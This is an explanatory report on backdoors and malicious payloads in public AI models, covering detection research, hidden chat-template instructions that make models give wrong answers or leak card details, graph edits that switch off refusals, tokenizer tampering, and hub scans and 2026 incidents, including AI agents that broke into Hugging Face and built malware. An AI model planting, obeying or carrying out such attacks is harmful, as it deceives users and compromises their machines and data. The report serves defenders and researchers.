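IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI, a much larger research programme on backdoors, in 2020. It covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing systems and malware detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built test models and ran a public leaderboard for detectors.

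*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), compares two main methods of detecting backdoors. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

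Trigger inversion searches for an input that switches on the malicious behaviour. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The search is far harder in language models. The trigger in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-reply test was five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length. Microsoft's scanner therefore extracts likely triggers from the model's memorised text before it tests them.

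Some TrojAI results were excellent within a narrow setting. In a round on malware detectors for PDF files, one method reached an AUROC of 0.99. It trained a classifier on models that the team knew to be clean or backdoored, and it measured which features of an input most influenced the answer. For language models, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) supplied Llama 2 models that NIST had altered by fine-tuning and with adapters. A known share of these models were poisoned.

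TrojAI has no single detection rate that a user could apply to a downloaded model. NIST warns that a leaderboard score describes a detector's performance only on that dataset, not its general quality. Reese and colleagues found that a method designed for images often failed on language and took considerable work to adapt.

They also found what they call natural Trojans, harmful shortcuts that a model picks up from ordinary training data. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that without planting anything. Detecting such a shortcut reveals a real weakness but is not evidence of an attack. The programme's summary describes language models as an unsolved security problem that makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

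TrojAI did not solve removal either. One of its best methods for image classifiers compares a model's activations on each input with its activations on 300 clean images, and corrects activations that look abnormal. With this method, the attack succeeded on only 7% of triggered images, and the model kept at least 96% accuracy on clean ones. But the method's developers first trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which they knew to be backdoored. In another test, replacing the clean images with images from a different domain raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 29%. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal methods can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be sure that the model is clean.

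### Statistics of adapter weights

Weight analysis may work better on adapters, because they are small and many people train them for the same base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* examined 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B without running the model. The method calculates each adapter's singular values, which measure how strongly it changes the model in each of its main directions, and flags adapters whose values are unusually distributed.

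The reported accuracy is 97%, with under 2% false positives. If both figures cover all 500 adapters, the method made about 15 mistakes, wrongly flagging fewer than eight clean adapters and missing at least eight of the 100 poisoned ones. That is still much better than calling every adapter clean, which would be right 80% of the time. All the adapters in the test belonged to one base model, so the method might need new reference adapters for each of the many other base models on a hub.

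Lelle also found signs of the backdoor in the prompt-injection filter's behaviour and in the statistics of its weights. This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' expectation that ordinary poisoning leaves detectable traces.

Other backdoors may be harder to separate from a model's normal workings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers that make the model switch languages. The triggers succeed up to 99% of the time and work through parts of the model that already handle languages, so an inspector looking for a separate malicious component would not find one.

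### What keeps these tests from running on every upload

A detector that tests behaviour has to load and run the model, so like ModelTracer it needs an isolated machine. Testing behaviour takes far more computing than reading a list of imports, but it may be feasible. Assuming one hour on one graphics card per model, testing the roughly 750,000 models that Zhao and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would have kept 1,000 cards busy for about a month. A blog post also called *Sleeper agents* reproduces Microsoft's method on a seven-billion-weight model with one free cloud graphics card. Much larger models would take more time and hardware.

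False alarms are a harder problem. If 2% of clean models failed a test, the hub would have to investigate about 15,000 harmless repositories. When a file scanner flags a model, a reviewer can look up the suspicious function. But a backdoor detector might produce only a string of text that changes the model's answers, and the reviewer would have to decide whether someone planted it.

A public hub also doesn't know what the attacker wants, so it would have to consider every use its visitors might make of a model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* assumes a defender who has the weights and knows the attack's objective, as a bank might when checking whether a model has been backdoored to approve fraudulent loans. Hubs also host image and audio models, language models with far more than the 14 billion weights in Microsoft's tests, and adapters that can be tested only with the right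 base model.

Attackers could also adapt. A hub's detector would be most useful if the public could check how it works, but an attacker could then run it before uploading a model and keep training until the model passed. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that their scanner could no longer rely on finding a fragment of it. They did not test the scanner against such a model, and Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

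## Attacks that fit neither class cleanly

File payloads harm the machine that loads a model, while weight backdoors corrupt the model's answers. Researchers have built attacks that run code to corrupt the answers, and others that corrupt the answers without changing any weights. A user who knows only the two standard classes may run the wrong check for these attacks.

### Code that changes the model in memory

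Sleepy Pickle, an attack from 2024, begins as an ordinary file payload. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a version in which the attacker uses fickling to add a function to a pickle file that holds a real model. When the victim loads the file, the function runs and alters the model that the unpickler has just rebuilt, rather than opening a reverse shell. It can overwrite some of the weights or replace the model's own Python functions with versions that tamper with its inputs and outputs.

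Trail of Bits demonstrated the weight change on GPT-2-XL, an older language model, using a modified version of ROME, the fact-editing technique, to compute a small edit that would make the model claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. The payload applied this edit after the model loaded and increased the file size by less than 0.1%. It first checked the computer's time zone, so an attacker could limit the attack to one region.

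In another demonstration, the payload replaced the function that runs the model. The new function recorded everything users submitted, and when a document contained a secret word, it returned the whole record as the model's output. Like a weight backdoor, this attack has a trigger, but Python code checks for it and the weights are not involved.

The payload runs when the file loads, and it harms people who later use the application. The tensors on disk are unmodified, so a backdoor detector that extracted only the tensors would find nothing wrong. A detector that loaded the file normally would run the payload and examine the altered model, unless its computer was in a time zone where the payload leaves the model unchanged.

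A file scanner is the better tool here because the file contains code. Trail of Bits argues that determined attackers can get past both pickle scanners and restricted unpicklers, and it recommends safetensors instead, but it reports no scanner tests of Sleepy Pickle. Tests by Liu and colleagues support its view of denylists, which missed nearly all of the 133 functions they tried, but allowlists did much better in the same research.

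Switching one model to safetensors may not be enough, because a malicious pickle file does not have to contain a model. Its code can alter a model that the same program has loaded from somewhere else.

### Instructions in the chat template

An attacker can also take a legitimate GGUF file, rewrite its chat template without changing the weights, and upload the result under a new name. When the user's latest message contains a certain phrase, the new template puts the attacker's instruction at the top of the prompt, above the application's own instructions, where the user does not see it. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original. The change takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds.

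Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe first published their tests of this attack in February 2026 and have since extended them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* covers 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. The researchers ran each model with the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase, so they could separate the effect of the template from any effect of the phrase itself.

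One test used factual questions with known answers, 500 for each combination. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the clean template and no trigger, the models averaged 89.6% accuracy. Adding only the phrase or only the altered template moved that figure by about 1.7 points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. Llama-3.1-70B dropped to 0.2%, while the Qwen family scored highest at about 25%. The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

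In a test with a different phrase, the models were told to include the attacker's web address. They did so in 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when it had to go in a hidden comment, and 67% when they had to encode it. No model included the address in any of the other three combinations.

The researchers repeated their tests on three of the models with four inference engines (programs that load and run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed from the llama.cpp results by less than 5% on average. This is expected because each engine fills in the template before the model processes anything.

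An altered template can do more than produce wrong text when the model has tools. The researchers put one into a model that drove browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. The trigger was the pair of labels "Card Number" and "CVV", which any checkout page might show. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached a checkout.

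Neither kind of scanner from the earlier sections helps much here. The researchers uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face and recorded one of the clean scan results before removing the files. The hub's scanners look for malware signatures and dangerous code, and the template contained only ordinary conditions and loops. A weight-based detector would be examining a clean model. Microsoft's scanner would have no poisoned training text to extract, because the attacker did no training.

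But the template is text, so a user can compare it line by line with the original publisher's version and find the added condition. The researchers warn that many organisations customise templates for good reasons, so flagging every difference would produce many false alarms. They suggest scanning instead for templates that combine a loop over the messages, a test of the user's words against a fixed phrase, and an instruction inserted afterwards. They say this would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, although an attacker who expected the scan could encode the phrase or spread the condition over several blocks.

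Such a check looks practical for a hub. In April 2026 Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to read. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, calls templates "deterministic, inspectable artifacts" and blames the gap on people not treating them as security-relevant code. Fogel works for Pillar, which sells a product that scans for malicious templates. The researchers reported the attack to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, an application for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote up the extended study.

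A template can also carry the kind of payload found in malicious model files. In 2024 a security researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, filled in templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run commands on the user's machine. Version 0.2.72 patched the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, by restricting what a template may do. The patch does not stop hidden instructions, which use only features that every template needs.

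### One changed word in the tokenizer

A language model reads and writes numbers, and its tokenizer holds the list that matches each number to a piece of text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in this list for Microsoft's Phi-4. One edit made the number for `ls`, a command that lists files, stand for `rm .env`, which deletes a file where developers often keep passwords. When a user asked the model to run `ls`, the model chose the correct number, but the computer received the delete command. Another edit added to every tool request a command that sent the machine's stored keys to an outside server.

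These edits have no trigger. They take effect whenever the model uses the altered entry, and the weights, the architecture and the template can all be clean. They also work with safetensors, because the list is in a separate text file, `tokenizer.json`. In GGUF, the list is part of the model file. Scanners that look for code or suspicious weights will not flag the edit, but comparing the list with the publisher's copy would reveal it.

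### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can build a backdoor into a model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier with an added path that ran directly from the input image to a late layer. The path added almost nothing for a normal image, but when the image contained a small checkerboard, it added a number large enough to outweigh everything else. On a standard ten-category image set, the model correctly classified 80.2% of clean images and 10.0% of images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing.

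The researchers then retrained the model from scratch on photographs of faces. This removed two weight backdoors that they tested for comparison, but the checkerboard still worked because the added path contained no learned weights to overwrite.

This version could make the classifier fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that a direct path from the input to the output is a visible sign of the attack, so a cautious user could reject any architecture that has one.

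Later work removed the first of these limits. HiddenLayer (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a technique that edits a model's computation graph, the list of operations the model carries out. Formats such as ONNX store this graph in the model file. In an image classifier, HiddenLayer added operations that checked for pure red pixels and, if they were present, changed the answer to "tench", a kind of fish. HiddenLayer also altered an object detector to stop reporting a person next to a cup. Neither attack required training or ran a command on the host.

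The same method works on language models. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) edited the graphs of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 so that a secret word switched off the models' refusals. The unmodified models refused every harmful request in the test, while the edited ones complied with 62% and 70% of them. The extra operations slowed the models by about 1.2%, which users would be unlikely to notice.

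*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) compares a graph backdoor with a weight backdoor in a small model that detects people in camera images. The graph backdoor worked on every triggered image, both before and after further training on clean data. The weight backdoor's success rate fell from 74% to 36% after the same training. Ring and Divyanshu describe this as more than halving, but their clean model also gave the attacker's answer on 36% of triggered images, so the training seems to have removed the backdoor completely. The weight backdoor was weak to start with and had cut the model's ordinary accuracy by nine points. The backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents survived much stronger retraining, so this comparison does not show that fine-tuning usually removes weight backdoors.

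An architecture backdoor corrupts a model's output when the model runs. A file scanner that searches for shell commands would miss it in an ONNX graph, where it consists of ordinary arithmetic. A detector that compares weights with the original would also miss it if the weights are unchanged. The right tool inspects the graph. HiddenLayer says its commercial scanner detects these backdoors, and Protect AI's Guardian has rules for suspicious graphs in ONNX and TensorFlow files. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, note that nobody has publicly shown that the branches Guardian flagged can be triggered.

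Safetensors does not store the architecture, so an attacker who uses that format would have to put the extra path in the repository's Python code. This makes the attack hard to classify. The attacker's code runs on the victim's machine, which fits the definition of a file payload, but it only changes the model's answers.

Reviewers can read this code but often miss the backdoor. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added path. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants compared clean and backdoored code for two models that handle images and text. Ten preferred the backdoored version of one of the models. After the researchers warned them that a backdoor might be present, one participant found it in one model and nobody found it in the other. Several suspected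 harmless code instead. The sample is small, but a warned reviewer is better placed to find a backdoor than most users who download a model.

Users can detect changes to a graph by comparing it with a trusted copy, without relying on a reviewer to spot them. Schulz and colleagues recommend that publishers release a cryptographic fingerprint of each graph for this purpose, but this works only if users already trust the publisher. A search for suspicious operations is easier to evade. Schulz and colleagues disguised their test for the secret word as a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model.

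### Malware stored among the weights

An attacker can also hide a program in a model's weights. The toy classifier from earlier has a weight of 0.1, stored as the bytes `CD CC CC 3D`. The first byte affects the weight least, and replacing it with any other value changes the weight by less than 0.000002. An attacker could therefore store one byte of malware in each weight with hardly any effect on the model's answers.

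*EvilModel* (2021) describes how to hide much larger amounts of data by replacing whole weights. According to *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the method picks weights that have little influence on the output. It fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image classifier, about a fifth of the file, and lowered the model's accuracy by about 1%. Antivirus programs did not recognise the malware because the method breaks it up and scatters it.

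The hidden bytes do nothing until another program collects them, reassembles them and runs the result. That program could be in a pickle payload or the repository's Python code, or it could already be on the victim's machine. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of hidden malware, describes designs that install the malware only after the model produces a particular output. An attacker could then set off the malware by sending the model the right input. Such an attack has a trigger, as a weight backdoor does, but it harms the host machine.

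A file scanner can find the collecting program if the program is in a file the scanner reads. Tools that look for unusual patterns in the bytes, such as those Gilkarov and Dubin have worked on, might find the malware itself. A backdoor detector would probably find neither, because the model's behaviour barely changes. Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes a collecting program in the pickle instructions but copies the hidden bytes. Rounding the weights for GGUF would scramble bytes stored this way.

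### A payload that alters other people's models

In February 2024, HiddenLayer demonstrated a hijack of Hugging Face's conversion service that shows how a payload in one file can lead to a weight backdoor in another. The service loaded each submitted file with PyTorch's ordinary loading function, so a payload in the file ran on the service. An official bot then proposed the safetensors version to the repository's owner.

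HiddenLayer's first attempt failed because the converter rejected files whose size changed by more than 1%. The researchers made the payload replace the size check with a harmless function, and the conversion went through. They also got the service to contact their own server, so an attacker could have stolen the bot's access token, though they did not take it. In their own imitation of the service, they showed that a payload could stay active and affect later users.

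Owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Microsoft and Google, which together had 905 models on the hub, had accepted its changes to some of their repositories. HiddenLayer reported no evidence that anyone had abused the service.

The attack has two stages, and each needs a different check. The submitted pickle file contains code, which a file scanner may find. If the attacker then alters the weights during conversion, a scan of the resulting safetensors file would correctly find no malicious code but would miss the backdoor. Since conversion should copy every tensor exactly, an owner could check for changes by repeating it on an isolated machine and comparing the tensors.

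### Which division survives

Sorting these attacks by where they are stored helps a user decide which file to inspect or replace, but it doesn't show what the attack does. A pickle file can hold a reverse shell or Sleepy Pickle, and a template can hold a shell command or a hidden instruction. Broader categories are even less useful for choosing a check. For example, MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* technique covers changed weights, changed architectures and embedded malware.

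Sorting by effect separates attacks on the machine from attacks on the model's answers. After an incident, this helps the victim decide whether to investigate the computer or the model's past outputs. It is a poor guide to detection, however. Template attacks and weight backdoors both corrupt answers, but running a detector on the weights won't find a bad template. The distinction is also less clear for agents, because a model with shell access can damage the computer through its answers.

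A better way to choose a scanner is to ask whether anyone can read the harmful instruction without running the model. If the instruction is a function call, a template condition or a branch in a graph, an inspector can find the rule and read it. Anyone can also print a model's weights, and some detectors find statistical traces of a backdoor in them, but reading the numbers doesn't reveal what the trigger is or what it does.

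| Attack | Where the attacker stores it | What it harms | Can someone read the instruction without running the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell in a pickle file | Pickle instructions | The host | Yes, as imports and calls |
| Sleepy Pickle | Pickle instructions | The model's answers and its users' data | Yes, but only in the file; the altered weights exist only in memory |
| Template backdoor | Template text | The model's answers | Yes, as a condition and an instruction |
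| Tokenizer tampering | Vocabulary list | The text that comes out of the model | Yes, most easily by comparing it with the original |
| Architecture backdoor | Python code or a graph | The model's answers | Yes, as extra operations, though reviewers often miss them |
| Malware among the weights | Weights, plus a separate program | The host | Yes for the program that starts the malware; the hidden bytes are inert |
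| Conversion hijack: submitted file | Pickle instructions | The conversion service | Yes |
| Conversion hijack: altered output | Weights | The model's answers | No |
| Weight backdoor | Weights | The model's answers | No |

A "yes" means that a better scanner or a comparison with a trusted copy could catch the attack, even if today's scanners don't. For example, Hugging Face's scanners passed the poisoned templates because they weren't designed to look for hidden instructions, but ordinary engineering could add that check. For the two rows marked "no", a user has to rely on statistical tests, tests of the model's behaviour, or knowing who trained the model and that nobody has changed it since, because reading the file more carefully would not help.

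When Schulz and colleagues turned their condition into a matrix multiplication, they made a readable rule more like a set of unexplained numbers. An attacker who took this further could make the graph look entirely normal, and the inspector would then face the same problem as with a weight backdoor.

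## What hub-wide scans and incident reports have found

Researchers who searched Hugging Face for malicious uploads have found file payloads and, more recently, hostile chat templates. The scans and incident reports below include no weight backdoor planted by a criminal or a government. But none of the scans tested how a model's weights affect its behavior, so their counts are useful for judging how common file payloads are, but almost useless for weight backdoors.

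### Searches for malicious code

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues ran a search tool called MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. By July it had covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, about 179 terabytes in all. MalHug extracted code from pickle-type files, Keras layers and dataset loading scripts without running it. It then searched this code for risky functions and traced where their data went. This let it detect, for example, a script that read a user's login name and passed it to a function that contacts an outside server. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

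Zhao and colleagues identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, with upload dates from March 2022 to June 2024. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a close relative and 15 used a Keras Lambda layer. Some of the 91 were probably harmless demonstrations, because the researchers' categories included "proof-of-concept". Manual review was essential because `getattr`, a function on MalHug's risky list, appeared 3,775 times in model files and the reviewers found no malicious use of it.

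Casey and colleagues ran ModelTracer, their tool for recording what a model does as it loads, on 12,973 models. It flagged 86 files. Of these, 72 only opened a connection from the machine to itself, which is harmless. The other 14 were malicious. Nine opened a reverse shell, three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". Two of the browser files contained a code comment about being "extra sneaky", which suggests that someone was practising.

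Casey and colleagues also checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found nothing the tracer had missed. That sample is too small to be reassuring. If the tracer had missed as many malicious files as it caught, a sample of 383 would still contain none of the missed ones about two-thirds of the time.

In early 2024, JFrog reported finding roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when a user loaded them. Most appeared to be benign proofs of concept, and Hugging Face had detected none of them, according to Goodin (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. The hub may still have flagged some of them without identifying the threat. When Casey and colleagues looked up one of their nine reverse-shell files, the hub had marked it as using `exec` but had not told users that it opened a connection to a stranger's server.

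These three counts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The reverse-shell code that Casey and colleagues published matches, almost line for line, the code that Zhao and colleagues found in a model called baller10. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that it resembled a model JFrog had already reported. The account that published baller10 had published ten malicious models, and all nine reverse shells that Casey and colleagues traced use the same code. A few authors, or people copying them, may therefore have produced much of what all three groups found.

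### Searches for hostile templates

MalHug skipped GGUF files because Zhao and colleagues rated the format as secure. Later surveys filled part of this gap by examining the chat templates in GGUF files.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a survey of over 116,000 GGUF models. The survey's developers ran each model's template in a sandbox and searched it for suspicious strings. About 70 models looked suspicious, but only one was dangerous, and it contained a security researcher's exploit.

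Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a Splunk survey of the 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. His program downloaded only the first 20 MB or so of each file, which is enough to read the chat template. After removing duplicates and noise, he had about 50 templates to inspect, and none was malicious. He concluded that template poisoning was plausible but "currently unexploited".

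On an undated page, the developers of a scanner called *Canary* report a different result for a similar number of models: 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 GGUF models. Twenty contained commands that would run only in a loader that fills in templates without a sandbox. The other four ran no code but changed the model's answers. One of these, in a repository called n0ni/test-qwen2.5-7B, added a link to the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

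It is unclear how much of this was hostile. The word "test" in that repository's name suggests an experiment, and the developers describe their findings as "review prompts, not verdicts", though they also claim no false positives. Hodgkinson may have missed some of these templates, or their authors may have uploaded them after January. He inspected 50 templates, while a count in April 2026 found 3,130 distinct ones in the hub's GGUF files, so his filtering could have removed rare templates, and malicious ones are likely to be rare.

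In the widest search, on 26 November 2026, the security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

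The five models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so this is not a count of victims, despite the article's title. Loading one of these files also did not by itself infect a machine. The user had to take another step, and nobody has published how many did.

| Search | Date of data | Models examined | Malicious models found | What the search could not see |
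|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | July 2024 | 705,991 | 91 (1 in 7,800) | GGUF files, restricted repositories, code that avoids the listed functions, weight backdoors |
| Casey and colleagues | 2024 | 12,973 | 14 files (1 in 930) | Payloads that act only after loading, weight backdoors |
| Survey on Ecosyste.ms | Undated | Over 116,000 GGUF | 1 | Anything outside the template |
| Hodgkinson | January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF | 0 | Programs hidden at the end of a file, weight backdoors |
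| *Canary* | Undated | About 185,000 GGUF | 24 (1 in 7,700) | Weight backdoors |
| Düzgün | November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 (1 in 650,000) | Models that the hub had already removed, weight backdoors |

The studies in the table counted different things, so the roughly 700-fold gap between the highest and lowest rates doesn't mean that the hub became 700 times safer. Casey and colleagues counted files, including harmless pranks. Düzgün counted models that were still online and carried a working attack through a template or hidden bytes. His scan also captured the hub on a single day, whereas MalHug ran for three months. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from another malicious campaign two days before malspark's scan, and a snapshot would have missed all of them.

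Casey and colleagues' tracer stopped recording as soon as each model had loaded. Nearly half of the malicious models that Ali and Case later confirmed acted only when run, so a tracer like this might have missed them.

### How the attacks changed

One simple early find, reported by JFrog, was baller423/goober2, a model that opened a reverse shell. The related model baller10 did the same when a user loaded it, starting PowerShell on Windows or a standard command shell on other systems. The ten models from star23, the account that published baller10, connected to servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, which may have been proxies. The repositories were labeled "for research use" and warned users not to download them, but the connections worked, and a victim could not have known whether a researcher or an attacker controlled the server.

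In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two more PyTorch models that opened reverse shells. These were the deliberately broken pickle files that got past PickleScan, and ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. Screenshots suggest the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

The files probably had little effect, because the attacker had packed them in the 7z archive format, which PyTorch's ordinary loading function can't open. Zanki, who analysed them for ReversingLabs, thought they looked like tests of a new method. JFrog's researchers were more concerned. They pointed out that payloads written for research usually avoid harm, while these opened working shells. One of the models was named ballr7, which resembles the names from 2024.

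Criminal intent is much clearer in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository from May 2026. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers told visitors to run a batch file on Windows or a Python script called `loader.py` on other systems, so they did not need to exploit a model format. On Windows machines, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, and Discord and Telegram credentials.

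The repository reached the top of the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported that HiddenLayer believed someone had "almost certainly" inflated these figures. If so, the download count reflects the attackers' effort to look popular, and the number of infected computers is unknown. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar script, all from one account. At least four had GGUF in their names. Someone who chose one of these because GGUF files can't run code on loading would still have infected their computer by running the accompanying script.

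Attackers have also used datasets. Zhao and colleagues found a dataset script that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another that sent details of the user's system to an outside server. In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face itself. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the attacker used a dataset loader and a template in the dataset's configuration to run code on one of the company's processing machines. The attacker then stole cloud credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face attributed the attack to an unidentified system of AI agents, and in an August 2026 technical report OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

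Hugging Face reported no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models. Someone with write access to the hub's storage could replace a trusted model's weights without its publisher's knowledge. The hub can check for this by comparing the cryptographic fingerprints of stored files with earlier records, but this comparison can't reveal a backdoor that a model's owner added before uploading it.

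### The campaigns of November 2026

The two campaigns that malspark discovered used GGUF models that their publishers advertised as uncensored. According to ThreatRoundup, an account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two held models with a Windows program added after the last tensor, where the loading software never reads. Safetensors would not have allowed this, because its loader rejects a file whose tensors don't fill it exactly.

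The chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November the account replaced them, and the models then began every answer with a line of PowerShell. Pasting that line into a terminal would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program, ollie, records keystrokes, steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, takes pictures with the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency while the computer is idle. Anyone who downloaded the files before 26 November had the program on disk but not the template that produced the PowerShell line. The two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and some of those presumably predate the change.

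The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. That phrase is common, but a model without a tool for running commands could not carry out the instruction, so the risk was to people who had connected the model to an AI agent with PowerShell access. The script fetched further code, which Düzgün did not recover.

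No antivirus engine or pickle scanner flagged the live files, according to ThreatRoundup. Hugging Face removed the five models on 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, according to 黃 (2026), *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, published by the Hong Kong news site HK01.

Earlier that week, JFrog had caught an account whose malicious models seemed to be the work of an AI agent called ARTEX, which uses a language model to carry out attacks. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. On 24 November the account published a fake Llama model with three ways to start a program that steals credentials:

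- Python files that run if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`.
- Two malicious pickle files, which PyTorch's default restricted loading blocks.
- A chat template that tries to escape its sandbox, which Transformers prevents but some model servers do not.

The program sent whatever it stole to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so its traffic would have looked like ordinary use of the hub. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the account returned under a new name with a model that had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and the hub displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

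The baller models, nullifAI and lqc_model (the fake Qwen2 model from March 2026) used only pickle. The fake Privacy Filter used only a script, and the Mir2k and timdedid campaigns used templates. The breach of Hugging Face combined a script with a template, and the ARTEX agent used all three methods.

PyTorch's switch to restricted loading by default in early 2025 may explain the move away from pickle. But eight incidents are too few to establish a trend, and researchers were also looking in different places. MalHug, for example, could not have found a hostile template in 2024 because it did not scan templates.

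### Why the records contain no criminal weight backdoors

Everything found in these scans and reports worked through code or through instructions that a person could read. The weight backdoors in earlier sections came from researchers and security companies. This doesn't prove that criminals and governments avoid planting weight backdoors. The gap has two possible explanations, and they have very different consequences for someone choosing a model.

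One explanation is that such attacks are rare because malicious files are more profitable. Lelle's and Red Hat's cheap adapters showed that training costs are not the obstacle. A password stealer is useful on almost any computer and works within seconds, but a backdoored model earns the attacker nothing until someone deploys it for a task the attacker cares about, connects it to valuable data or decisions, and lets the trigger reach it.

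The recent campaigns fit this explanation, since the attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter and Mir2k wanted passwords and wallets, and neither group needed to train a model to get them. Some criminals have used Hugging Face to distribute malware that doesn't involve models at all. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app that fetched its malicious component from a Hugging Face repository.

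The timdedid campaign is the most informative case because the attackers wanted a model that misbehaves on a particular phrase, as a backdoor in the weights would provide, and got it by editing a template. The edit takes a few lines of text and no graphics card. As long as users rarely read templates, criminals have little reason to put the same trigger in the weights.

This argument is weaker for governments. A state agency that wants insecure code in a rival's software, or wrong answers from a particular organisation's model, might accept a long wait and a small chance of success, and it would value the lack of evidence. We can learn little about what such an attacker would do from the behaviour of password thieves.

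The other explanation is that weight backdoors exist on public hubs but nobody sees them. Suppose a hub has k backdoored models, and a scan detects each one independently with probability d. The chance that the scan reports none is:

```
P(no detections) = (1 − d)^k
```

The scans in the table did not test for weight backdoors, so their detection rate, d, is effectively zero. They would report no backdoored models whether the actual number, k, was zero or ten thousand. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a detection rate of 0.88 on models with fixed malicious replies. If a scan had that rate and there were three backdoored models, it would miss all three only about 0.2% of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence against there being that many.

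Incident reports also tend to miss backdoored weights, because investigators usually start from a suspicious file, an odd process or a connection to an unknown server. A backdoored coding assistant that suggests a vulnerable function leaves none of these, and its owner would probably take the suggestion for an ordinary mistake.

Weight backdoors could also come to light without a hub scan. An accomplice could talk, police could seize the attacker's computer, or a user could stumble on the trigger. If criminals had been planting these backdoors in large numbers for years, some of this would probably have happened. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are not common, but it applies mainly to criminals, since a government could keep a handful of targeted backdoors secret for much longer.

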